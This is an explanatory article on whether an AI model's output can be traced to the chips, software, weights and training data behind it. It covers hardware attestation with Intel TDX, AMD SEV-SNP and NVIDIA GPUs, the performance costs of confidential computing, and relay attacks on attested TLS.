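# Can an AI model's output be traced back to the hardware that produced it?

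## What would it mean to trace an AI output back to hardware?

Tracing an AI output back to hardware means starting from something a model produced, such as a paragraph of text, and checking which machine produced it, what that machine was running and how the model was made. Most of the tools come from computer security. Processors and security chips can produce signed reports of what software a machine has loaded, and software engineers can record which parts went into a program. Researchers and chip makers are now applying both methods to AI models, which customers often use only through another company's service.

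Suppose a hospital pays for an AI service and receives a written answer that summarizes a patient's record and suggests a dose. The dose is later disputed. The hospital asks the company that runs the service (the operator) which chips computed the answer, which software ran on them, which weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that software had loaded, and which data the model was trained on.

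The text of the answer will not settle any of this. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method for catching providers who send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It assumes that no single response can reveal the swap, so the method needs a batch of responses and a copy of the claimed model to score them with. With 200 requests, it caught a provider swapping one request in ten at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but in one of the others it never caught the swap. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell models from their quantized copies (the same weights, stored at lower precision to save money) by their text alone, and accuracy stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. Both methods are for judging a service over many answers, but the hospital has only one,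 so it needs a record from the moment the machine produced it.

### Four separate claims

The hospital's inquiry contains four claims about the answer, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

The chip claim is that a genuine processor of a stated make ran the computation. Even a perfect proof of this would not establish the other claims, because a genuine chip runs whatever program its operator gives it. The software claim is that a particular serving program, with its safety filters and settings, was running. An ordinary serving program loads whichever weight file the operator selects, so identifying the program does not identify the model.

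The next claim, the weights claim, is that one particular file of weights produced the answer. The data claim behind it is that those weights came from a stated training run on stated data. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain that the weights claim does not establish the data claim, because a fingerprint of the weight file authenticates the file but reveals nothing about how it was produced. In their example, an attacker breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a hidden backdoor, and the file still comes with valid paperwork. An outsider cannot expose the fraud by repeating the training and comparing the results, since two honest runs of the same procedure also end in different weights.

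The reverse inferences also fail. A complete, accurate record of how a developer trained a model does not show that the hospital's answer came from that model rather than a cheaper one. Identifying the weights does not identify the chips, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on other hardware.

The claim about training data is the furthest removed from the model's answer, but it can matter most. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

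All four claims together would establish where the answer came from, but not that the dose was correct or that anyone had authorised the system to suggest one. People would still have to judge how much weight to give that origin. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy for governing the identities of AI agents and other automated systems, similarly argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is insufficient for governance.

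### The basic terms

A small set of terms covers nearly every scheme for supporting the four claims.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A short fixed-length fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data change at all | Editing "5 mg" to "50 mg" gives the answer a different hash |
| Signature | A code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a record, and that anyone can check with the matching public key | The operator signs its log entry for the answer |
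| Measurement | The hash that a machine takes of software, a model or a dataset on loading or using it | The server hashes the weight file as it loads it |
| Attestation | A signed statement of measurements, made with a key that the hardware protects from its operator | The server's processor signs a statement of the software it has loaded |
| Nonce | A fresh random number in a record, which shows that the record is not an old one replayed | The hospital sends a random number and finds it again in the signed statement |
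| Binding | Placing one record's hash inside another signed record, so that nobody can swap either unnoticed | The processor's signed statement includes the hash of the answer |
| Provenance | The recorded history of how a dataset, model or output came about | A file lists the datasets and the training run behind the weights |
| Transparency log | A public append-only list of records in which anyone can detect later deletion or alteration | The publisher of the serving software lists the hash of every release there |

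"Attestation" also has a looser sense in AI governance. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies the word to technical assurances about a model's performance or fairness, and cites a software vendor that uses attestations to document a model's approved use. Such statements need no hardware key and would not show the hospital what ran.

A hash identifies software without describing it. If the hospital learns the hash of the serving software, that hash is useful only once somebody connects it to a program that somebody has read. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the specifications for security chips, likewise says that a software hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit. A transparency log cannot guarantee that anyone inspected the software, but it does stop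 an operator from quietly deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterwards.

Attestation also requires a place where the measured software can run out of the operator's reach. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides this: it is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it only for computation, so the operating system and administrators outside the TEE cannot read it. Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. A confidential virtual machine puts a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside the TEE, so existing AI software can run there without a rewrite. AMD, Intel and Arm all have designs for one. Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 has its own TEE support. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues,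 2026), which attests operations on language models using Intel's confidential virtual machines and the H100, does not aim to defend against physical attacks on the hardware. RAND's guide, by contrast, repeats a vendor's description of such TEEs as tamper-proof against physical access.

In his talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell (2025), executive director of the Confidential Computing Consortium, combined these pieces into a full chain. A developer trains the model inside a TEE, which signs a certificate containing hashes of the data and the training program. The developer embeds that certificate in the system that will answer questions and runs this system in a TEE too, which signs its own certificate. The hospital's answer could then be traced through both certificates to the original datasets. Bursell presented only a design, with a single TEE at each step. Asked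 about models that need many accelerators at once, he replied that standards for this were still being developed. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) wrote that hardware-rooted attestation does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

### Who checks whom

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes an architecture for remote attestation, in which one computer proves its state to another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, released it as an informational document. It gives the parties to this exchange common names but prescribes no message format.

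In its scheme, the attester is the machine whose state is in question. The verifier evaluates what the attester sends, and the relying party acts on the result. The verifier uses information from two other parties. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the hardware can measure and sign reliably, in statements called endorsements. A reference value provider publishes the known-good measurements.

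Suppose the hospital wants assurance before it sends its question. As the relying party, it asks its verifier for a nonce and passes it on to the operator's server, the attester. A protected component of the server gathers the measurements of the loaded software, adds the nonce and signs them together. The next section explains how the chips do this. The signed result is "evidence" in the IETF document's terminology, and on most hardware it takes the form of a quote, a signed record that a processor or security chip issues on request. The hospital cannot interpret the quote, so it forwards it to the verifier.

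The verifier now checks that the manufacturer's endorsement shows the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, that the nonce matches the one it issued, and that the measurements agree with the reference values. If all three checks pass, the verifier signs an attestation result and returns it. The hospital then applies its own policy, for instance that patient records may go only to one audited release of the software. Until the relying party has a result, it does not treat the attester as compliant.

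Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, after an employer who calls a candidate's former employers. In the alternative, the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier in advance and then shows the result to each customer. The verifier can be an outside firm or a program on the hospital's own computer. It should not be a service the operator controls, since the operator would then be checking its own evidence.

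The same worry applies to the reference values, where it is easier to overlook. If the operator supplies the "known-good" hash of its own secret software, a match shows only that the operator is running the software it hashed. The hospital can then tell that the software is the same as last month's, but not what it does. The match is much stronger evidence if an independent auditor has examined the software and published its hash.

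A matching nonce proves that the chip signed the statement after the nonce was created, but not that the measurements in the statement are equally recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a value may be much older than the signature over it. For example, a server that measured its software at start-up on Monday can sign the same measurement with a fresh nonce on Friday, without including anything that happened in between.

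The hospital's dispute also begins after the exchange ends. The IETF flow leads to a decision about a live machine, but the hospital is asking about an answer it already has, from a server that may since have restarted with other software. Chantasantitam and colleagues separate the initiator, who requests an operation, from the verifier, who examines the evidence later. As the initiator, the hospital would send a nonce with its question, receive the answer and the quote together, and file both. A regulator who opens the file a year later could still check the signature and the measurements, but would have to rely on the hospital's account of when it chose the nonce.

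### Why the operator's signed log is not enough

Operators already keep logs, and a simpler scheme would have them sign each entry, which would record the question, the answer, the model version and the time. The operator can also chain the entries with hashes to make later edits detectable.

Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that every field of such a log comes from the same software whose integrity is in question. If an operator has swapped the advertised model for a cheaper one, its software can still record the advertised name under a valid signature, because the signature shows only which key signed the entry, not what software held the key. Chaining the entries does not help, since it protects false entries from alteration as well as true ones.

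Sokolov compares the log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an outside investigator opens. He would keep both and bind them together. The log is still useful because attestation cannot show who authorised an action. In his test, a security chip's signed quote covered the hash of a logged outcome, a fresh nonce and a measurement representing the model. When he changed the model's measurement, the signature was still valid but the measurement no longer matched its reference value. Verification also failed when he checked an old quote against a new nonce, or a forged outcome against a genuine quote. The security chip was emulated in software and the "model" was a placeholder hash, so the test supports the logic of the binding but provides no evidence about real hardware.

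### Three strengths of evidence

The hospital could receive three kinds of evidence for its claims, and they differ in whom it has to believe.

A signed statement from the operator costs almost nothing and can cover all four claims, but the hospital has to take the operator's word for them. The statement is still useful because, if other evidence shows it is false, the operator cannot easily deny having made it.

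Hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", as Sokolov puts it, because the hospital relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator's word. The hospital must believe that the chip isolates and measures as designed, that the factory kept the signing keys safe, and that the reference values came from someone reliable. Attestation helps most when the chip maker and the operator are different companies, since the two would then have to collude to deceive the hospital. The Trusted Computing Group observes that cloud providers increasingly manufacture their own chips, which makes that separation less clear.

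The strongest evidence is a computation that others can check, either by running it again or by verifying a mathematical proof that it was done correctly. The hospital then doesn't have to trust the operator or the chip maker. A later section covers these methods. Their drawback for large models is the extra computation they require, and Cai and colleagues describe the overhead of proofs for large language models as substantial. Rerunning is also difficult because models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run may give a different answer unless the record specifies the random choices and the numerical details of the hardware.

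However, the ranking does not hold for every claim. A proof that certain weights yield the hospital's answer would be equally valid whichever processor did the work, so it can settle the weights claim but provides no evidence for the chip claim. For that, the hospital has to rely on attestation or on having someone inspect the machine. A complete chain is therefore likely to mix different kinds of evidence, and the data claim may rest on a much weaker kind than the weights claim does.

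### Who would use it, and against whom

The hospital is an example of a customer that wants to know whether it received what it paid for. An auditor who has examined a model might need assurance that the operator is still serving that model. A regulator might use the records to enforce rules. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act as an example of a law with requirements for training and data provenance that a developer may struggle to prove it has met without exposing confidential material. States that have made an agreement might use the records to check that a rival's data centres are staying within its limits.

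In all these cases the adversary is an operator who may lie. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the adversary controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, disks and network, and may try to forge attestation quotes. Cai and colleagues list ordinary motives for cheating, such as saving on computing costs or rerouting requests to another version of a model when the right one is overloaded. They also describe how a provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Occasional spot checks would miss this, which is one reason to want a record with every answer.

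A state is a far more capable adversary than a company trying to cut costs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that might disguise training as ordinary use by running their chips at half the normal rate. This would double the time or the number of chips needed for training, which may not deter a country willing to spend heavily, according to the paper. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a cluster that mixes compliant chips, which record their work, with malicious ones that exchange data without logging it.

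That last attack shows how much the users' needs differ. The hospital needs the record of one answer to be accurate. An inspector of another state's data centres also needs the records to be complete, because accurate records of some computations can't rule out others that weren't recorded.

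## How does a server prove which chips and software it is running?

A server proves which chips and software it is running with records that its chips sign. The manufacturer has certified that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor, which supports the claim about the chips. Hashes in the signed record support the claim about the software. Suppose the hospital's operator says that its service runs an audited release of the serving software on an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs. The processor and each GPU have separate keys and produce separate records, so the hospital's verifier has to check every record and establish that together they describe one working system.

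### Keys and certificates

NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPUs protect their keys. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieced together the H100's design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's drivers and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses in the GPU, where only a security processor inside the chip can read it. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at startup by mixing the fused secret with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip). It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. Changing the measured firmware would change the attestation key.

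A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The H100 has a chain of five certificates, which cover the attestation key, the individual device, the NVIDIA authority that provisioned the device, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root and uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a chain of false certificates beneath it.

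The verifier cannot check the fused key or the start-up code that NVIDIA fixed in the silicon, so the hospital has to assume that both are correct. They form the root of trust, on which all later checks depend. An attacker who extracted a signing key could forge quotes that pass every check.

### How a machine measures its software

A server starts in stages. Firmware starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the serving program. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and adds the hash to a protected register. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only update it by a fixed rule:

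new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. The register starts at zero, so after a machine loads firmware with hash F and then a kernel with hash K, the register holds H(H(0 || F) || K).

The register's final value depends on both what loads and the order in which it loads. For example, suppose H is a toy rule that triples the old value, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0, the firmware's measurement is 17 and the kernel's is 42. Loading the firmware gives 17, and then loading the kernel gives 3 × 17 + 42 = 93. The opposite order gives 42 and then 3 × 42 + 17 = 143, which the rule shortens to 43. If someone edits the kernel so that its measurement is 43, the correct order gives 94. If the register only added the measurements, it would hold 59 in either order, and the verifier couldn't tell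 which loaded first. The verifier needs to know the order because whatever loads first controls what loads after it.

An operator could easily cheat the toy rule by loading malicious firmware that measures 20 and then a file that measures 33, which would again bring the register to 93. Real machines use functions such as SHA-384, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that would produce a chosen register value. Malicious firmware can still report false measurements for everything that loads after it, but it cannot erase its own measurement, which the machine recorded before the firmware ran.

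The register is compact, which makes it convenient to sign. But if its final value does not match the reference value, the register alone does not show which component changed.

### An Intel quote, step by step

Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The operator's hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines on the host, has to load the hospital's virtual machine into memory, but the hospital has no reason to trust the hypervisor. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), Intel therefore places its own software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, where it runs in a protected mode of the processor. When the hypervisor adds a page of memory to the virtual machine, the module hashes the page's address and contents into a register called MRTD. Once the initial image (in practice, the virtual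 machine's firmware) is complete, the module closes MRTD to further changes.

Four more registers start at zero and follow the update rule above. The virtual firmware records its configuration in one, and the kernel and its start-up settings in another. A third is available for applications, and Intel reserves the last. These registers and MRTD hold the measurements that the hospital wants to see. The virtual machine turns them into a quote as follows.

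1. The hospital's verifier sends a nonce to an agent, a small program inside the virtual machine.
2. The agent passes the nonce to the TDX module as "report data", a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with anything it likes.
3. The processor assembles a report from the registers, the report data and the security versions of its own components. It adds an authentication code, which it computes with a secret key that only the processor can use.
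4. The agent sends the report to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs on the same server in a separate TEE. The enclave asks the processor to check the authentication code, and signs the report if the code is right.
5. The agent returns the signed report, which is now a quote, to the verifier.

Intel needs the quoting enclave because the authentication code can be checked only on the server, using the processor's secret key. The hospital does not have that key, but anyone can check the enclave's signature with a public key. The report passes through the operator's host on its way to the enclave, but any change made there makes the check fail.

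The enclave's signing key also needs a certificate. The enclave generates this key itself, and another Intel enclave certifies it with a key derived from the server's hardware. When someone registers the server, Intel checks that its processors and their firmware are in good standing, then issues a certificate for the hardware-derived key.

Besides making the usual checks of the nonce, signatures and reference values, the verifier confirms that Intel has not revoked any of the keys. It also checks the security versions in the report, because a genuine server with a known, unpatched flaw can still produce a valid quote.

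The hospital also needs to know that the patient record will reach only this virtual machine. The virtual machine can generate a key pair for its encrypted connections and put the hash of the public key in the report data. The quote then binds the connection to the measured software, so the operator cannot present one machine's quote while receiving the data on another.

### What AMD does differently

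In AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, a separate core on the chip called the AMD Secure Processor both measures the virtual machine and signs the report, without a quoting enclave. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes how this core updates a launch digest for each page of memory the hypervisor donates at start-up, by hashing the old digest together with the page and its metadata. Intel's update rule has the same form. The report also has a field for the virtual machine's own data. Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product, fills this field with a digest of both the nonce and the connection's public key.

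IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for AMD's attestation data, explains that an AMD chip derives its usual signing key from a secret unique to the device and from the patch levels of important components. A server with older firmware therefore signs with a different key, and AMD's certificate for that key lists the patch levels.

AMD also offers an alternative key, derived from a secret that AMD shares with a cloud provider. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, Amazon's cloud uses the per-chip key on servers dedicated to one customer and the alternative on shared servers. A hospital renting part of a shared server could therefore confirm that its report traces back to AMD, but could not tell from the signing key which chip signed it. Even a per-chip key identifies only the processor, not its location. Likewise, the fields that *Proof of Cloud* (2025)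 lists for an Intel quote describe the virtual machine's software, configuration and owner, but not the building that houses the server.

### Why a CPU quote is not enough

The GPU does most of the arithmetic for a large model, and its memory holds the weights, the question and the answer. An Intel or AMD quote alone protects none of this. When the GPU's confidential mode is off, its memory is the only place data remains in plaintext without hardware protection, according to *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential workloads across many servers.

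Gu and colleagues point out that administrators of the host can then read and modify the GPU's memory and control registers directly. A dishonest host could copy the patient record, or wait for the attested software to load the correct weights and then overwrite them in GPU memory. The disputed answer would come from an altered model, but every field of the CPU's quote would still be valid. The host could also install modified firmware on the GPU before assigning it to the virtual machine.

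Gu and colleagues tested how much of this access confidential mode removes, using a program to read the entire 16-megabyte window through which a host reaches an H100's registers. With the mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned non-zero values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned something else. NVIDIA does not document what all of these locations do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to stay open. The mode also blocks the host's access to the protected part of GPU memory.

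### The GPU's own report

Software inside the virtual machine has to verify the GPU separately. On the H100, it first checks the certificate chain and then requests a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also lists the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to fetch the matching reference manifests, NVIDIA's signed lists of permitted values. The verifier then compares every record with these lists. The user should let the GPU start accepting work only if all the records match.

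A match shows that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released. The hospital learns little about what that firmware does, because most of it is closed source. NVIDIA supplies the key, the firmware and the reference values, so the hospital depends on one company for every step of the GPU check.

The report also does not connect the GPU to the virtual machine's work. To make that connection, the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU use a handshake to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The CPU and GPU cannot read each other's protected memory, so the sender encrypts the data and puts it in an unprotected buffer. The receiver then decrypts it and checks that nobody has changed it. The host can access the buffer, but it cannot read the contents or redirect them unnoticed to another GPU, which would lack the keys.

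This protection is incomplete. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the data used to manage them in plaintext, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. A host could alter these pointers to repeat, reorder or skip commands. The researchers thought this might partly undermine the integrity of the computation and reported it to NVIDIA.

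The verifier now has two records that need to be linked. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a working method. The virtual machine collects the GPU report, combines it with details of the server, and places the result in the report data of its Intel quote. The result is presumably a hash, because the field holds only 64 bytes. Intel's signature then covers both records, so nobody can replace the GPU report without invalidating the quote.

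The virtual machine can instead check the GPU and refuse to start the model if the check fails. The hospital would then see only the Intel quote. Because the measured software includes the checking program, the hospital would infer that the GPU passed. This works only if somebody has audited the checking program.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* uses attestation of both chips mainly to prevent the operator from stealing the model's weights. The developer delivers the weights encrypted, and a separate service releases the decryption key only after the server has attested its state. For the hospital, the key's release shows that the server was able to load the model, but not that the model produced the answer the hospital received.

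### What the record leaves out

NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", after which it adds no delay to individual requests. But this means the hospital's attestation record predates its question. The virtual machines in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* renew their attestation about every 72 minutes, which shortens the time between attestation and the question but doesn't eliminate it.

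Even a new quote can be out of date. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains that if an operator patches the processor's internal code while the server is running, quotes do not reflect the change until the quoting enclave restarts. No mechanism then prompts the virtual machine to request a new quote, so customers depend on the cloud provider for timely updates.

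The same assessment covers live migration, in which an operator moves a running virtual machine to another server. A migration program and a policy from the platform's owner control the move. The quote includes measurements of this part of the system, but Intel's current design does not authenticate the program or set rules for the policy, so customers have to review both themselves. Intel has proposed building the program into the TDX module, which would take it out of the cloud provider's control.

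Measurements also cover only what a machine loaded, not how it behaves later. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the audited serving program to take control of it, the hash in the register does not change. NVIDIA's design document lists such application flaws among the risks its architecture does not address. Code that a program fetches and runs after start-up also goes unrecorded unless the program measures it.

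On an Intel server, MRTD and the first two of the four registers cover the firmware, its settings and the kernel. The most important omission for the hospital is the model's weights, which usually arrive later as a large file that the serving program opens.

The serving program can close this gap by hashing the weight file as it loads it and adding the hash to a register or to the report data. Chantasantitam and colleagues do this in PAL\*M. Their software measures an operation's inputs and outputs, including the model, and puts the measurements in the report data before requesting a quote. The processor signs whatever hash it receives without checking it against the weights. The hospital has to rely on the program to have hashed the right file, so the evidence about the weights is only as good as the evidence about the software.

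### What the protection costs

Operators are more likely to keep these protections on if they slow inference only slightly. NVIDIA says that inference on its Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing is "nearly identical (up to 98%)" to inference without it. In its own tests, the company ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on its HGX B300 system under Intel TDX, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, and changed only whether confidential computing was on. Turning it on reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, so the 98% figure is typical only of the better settings. NVIDIA also says that its HGX B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight GPUs at once, with encrypted links between them.

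*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) is the closest outside check. Their employer, Confidential.ai, appears to have a commercial interest in the technology, but they describe their set-up in detail and report unfavourable results as well as good ones. They ran each workload on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off. A well-configured model of 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. A smaller model on one GPU, with standard serving software, lost 34% to 39%.

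The GPU's arithmetic barely slowed in these tests, and the losses came from communication. Each submission of work from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because the command had to pass through an encrypted channel. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Bundling the submissions removes most of this delay. With the standard software, encrypted copying also forced the GPU to sit idle while each new token returned to the CPU. Asad and Grunseid showed that software patches could almost eliminate that loss on a single GPU. Training on eight GPUs still lost 10% to 13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links. The tests did not measure attestation time or traffic between servers.

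Results on the older H100 are worse. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single GPU from Google's cloud and ran two models on it at a fixed rate of requests. In confidential mode, the first token took 21.8% longer to arrive from the smaller model and 27.8% longer from the larger one, while throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%, respectively. (The paper gives throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential figure instead of the normal one.) Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, so the gap between their results and those for Blackwell could come from the older chip, the software settings or both. They also ran the tests with Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, switched off.

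On this evidence, an operator that serves models on recent GPUs with well-tuned software can't plausibly refuse attestation on the grounds that it slows the system down. A developer training a model has a better case for refusing, since a 10% slowdown on a large run is expensive.

### From one server to one rack

Eight GPUs are enough to serve many models, but the largest systems combine far more. NVIDIA's earlier racks paired its GPUs with a CPU called Grace. A GPU can use its confidential mode only with a CPU that has one too, and NVIDIA lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace. Grace's successor, Vera, supports it.

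The new CPU is part of Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that NVIDIA announced at CES in 2026. VentureBeat called it the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. NVIDIA says that the rack forms a single trusted execution environment with encrypted links throughout, and that a customer can check attestations of its CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values from NVIDIA. The company promises near-native performance but gives no measurements.

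If the design works as NVIDIA describes, a verifier could treat a rack of 72 GPUs as one machine instead of combining records from nine eight-GPU servers. A training run on thousands of GPUs would still produce dozens of attestations, one for each rack, and the developer would need another record to show that all the racks had worked on the same model.

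## Can a record show which physical machine did the work, and where?

A standard quote can show that a genuine chip of a stated type signed a record, and usually which individual chip it was. It contains no information about where the chip is or who controls it. Suppose the operator has promised the hospital that its questions go to the operator's own servers in Frankfurt. A valid quote would support only part of that promise, which combines four claims that people often treat as one.

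| Claim | Does a standard quote support it? | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip of this type signed the record | Yes | The manufacturer's list of revoked certificates |
| This individual chip signed it | Only if the signing key is unique to the chip | A trustworthy record of which server contains that chip |
| The chip is at this site | No | An inspection, or a timing test for the rough area |
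| The chip is in this owner's hands | No | Custody records, or a signed statement from the owner |

The key on Amazon's shared AMD servers, for example, is not unique to a chip. Where the key is unique, the hospital can tell that Monday's and Friday's quotes came from the same processor. But the chip's identity is just a number, which someone still has to link to a particular server.

Cloud operators can link a record to a physical machine and its location. According to the Trusted Computing Group, an operator's own checks can cover whether a device passed through the supply chain as expected and is in the expected data centre. Customers see little of this, but the operator can let them verify a serial number to reassure them that they got the machine they were promised. That check relies on the operator accurately reporting which machine should be doing the work, so it is of little use to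 a hospital that suspects the operator of lying.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that cloud attestation is insufficient because it matters where a TEE runs. Its author made the same case in a talk in November 2024. A working group that included people at Google then pushed for improvements to Intel's attestation system, but the effort faded when several members moved on to other things.

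### Is the quote from the machine at the other end?

Knowing a chip's identity helps the hospital only if the chip is in the machine the hospital is talking to. In a relay attack, someone passes off a genuine machine's attestation as another machine's. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) already described a compromised endpoint that claims properties belonging to a third system under the attacker's control. The hospital could check a valid quote from a server in Frankfurt while an unprotected machine elsewhere received the patient record.

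The usual defence is to link the quote to the connection by including, for example, the hash of the server's public key in the quote's report data. Most online services encrypt their web traffic with TLS, a protocol that opens each connection with a handshake in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. In attested TLS, the server also sends its quote, often during the handshake.

A group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that this link is weaker than its designers had assumed. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests of seven ways to bind a quote to a connection during the handshake. Four use a single value: the client's ordinary TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value that TLS derives early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these values. The researchers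 used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevented relays.

To carry out the attack, an attacker must first obtain a private key. The official entry for the vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, describes relay attacks that use "extracted ephemeral TLS keys", the short-lived private keys behind a server's connections. The theft does not show in the quote, because the processor does not check that only the virtual machine holds the key. A hash of the public key therefore ties the connection to the measured software only while the private key stays secret.

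Sardar and colleagues argue that an attacker would not need physical access to the server, because defective software could leak the key or generate a predictable one. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, but they do not claim that it broke any particular attested TLS product.

Choosing better report data may not fix the handshake. The key that finally encrypts the patient record depends on the handshake messages, which include the quote, so the quote cannot contain a hash of that key. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation performed only during the handshake may never be able to bind a quote to the application's traffic.

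The evidence for the basic finding is good. ESORICS, a European computer security conference, accepted the underlying paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, for 2026, and several vendors have published advisories confirming the problem in their products. The CVE entry has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. However, the September 2026 document that collects these results is the researchers' own draft, which the IETF has not endorsed, and Sardar is also promoting a competing design. The draft's tally of advisories also includes some that are not about relay attacks, such as a critical one about policies that fail to detect substituted software images.

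| System | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI | Published a relay advisory in March and two further critical advisories in August |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published a relay advisory in July |
| A sample implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium | The project archived the code in July |
| Privasys, a maker of confidential computing software | Published advisories in September and moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake |
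| Meta's Private Processing | Sardar's group still listed it as vulnerable in September |

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's product as the system Meta built for WhatsApp. In September, Sardar's group also listed Contrast as still vulnerable. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic of Cocos AI write that a new design ties the quote to the session and mitigates the original flaw. Much still depends on ordinary programming, however. One of Cocos AI's August advisories describes how its software could accept an AMD quote with empty report data, which has no link to any connection.

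A relay does less damage if the quote covers a hash of the answer, as in the filed record described earlier. An attacker with a stolen connection key could still read the hospital's question but could not make the attested software sign a different answer.

### Reaching the wrong genuine server

Even if relays were stopped, the hospital could not be sure it had reached Frankfurt. In a diversion attack, the connection goes to a different server that can present its own valid quote. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two designs that replace the ordinary TLS certificate, which certifies a server's name, with attestation evidence. The measurements do not include the server's name, so a connection can end up in another data centre, according to slides from a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a software conference.

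An ordinary certificate can be restored alongside the quote. IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a June draft, recommends that attestation complement the usual identity check rather than replace it. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, the version the working group adopted in July, explains that the usual check establishes trust in a server's network identifiers but gives no assurance about its hardware or software. The hospital needs both checks, but even together they show only that the server has the right name, so the operator could have put it in another country.

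The charter of the IETF working group *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* calls for a standard that binds attestation to the TLS connection, with formal analysis alongside the specification. The group may not change TLS itself, which limits how far it can repair the handshake. Contributors disagree about whether to attest during the handshake or after it. By late September 2026, the group had adopted only its use-cases document, and both rival protocols were still proposals from individual contributors.

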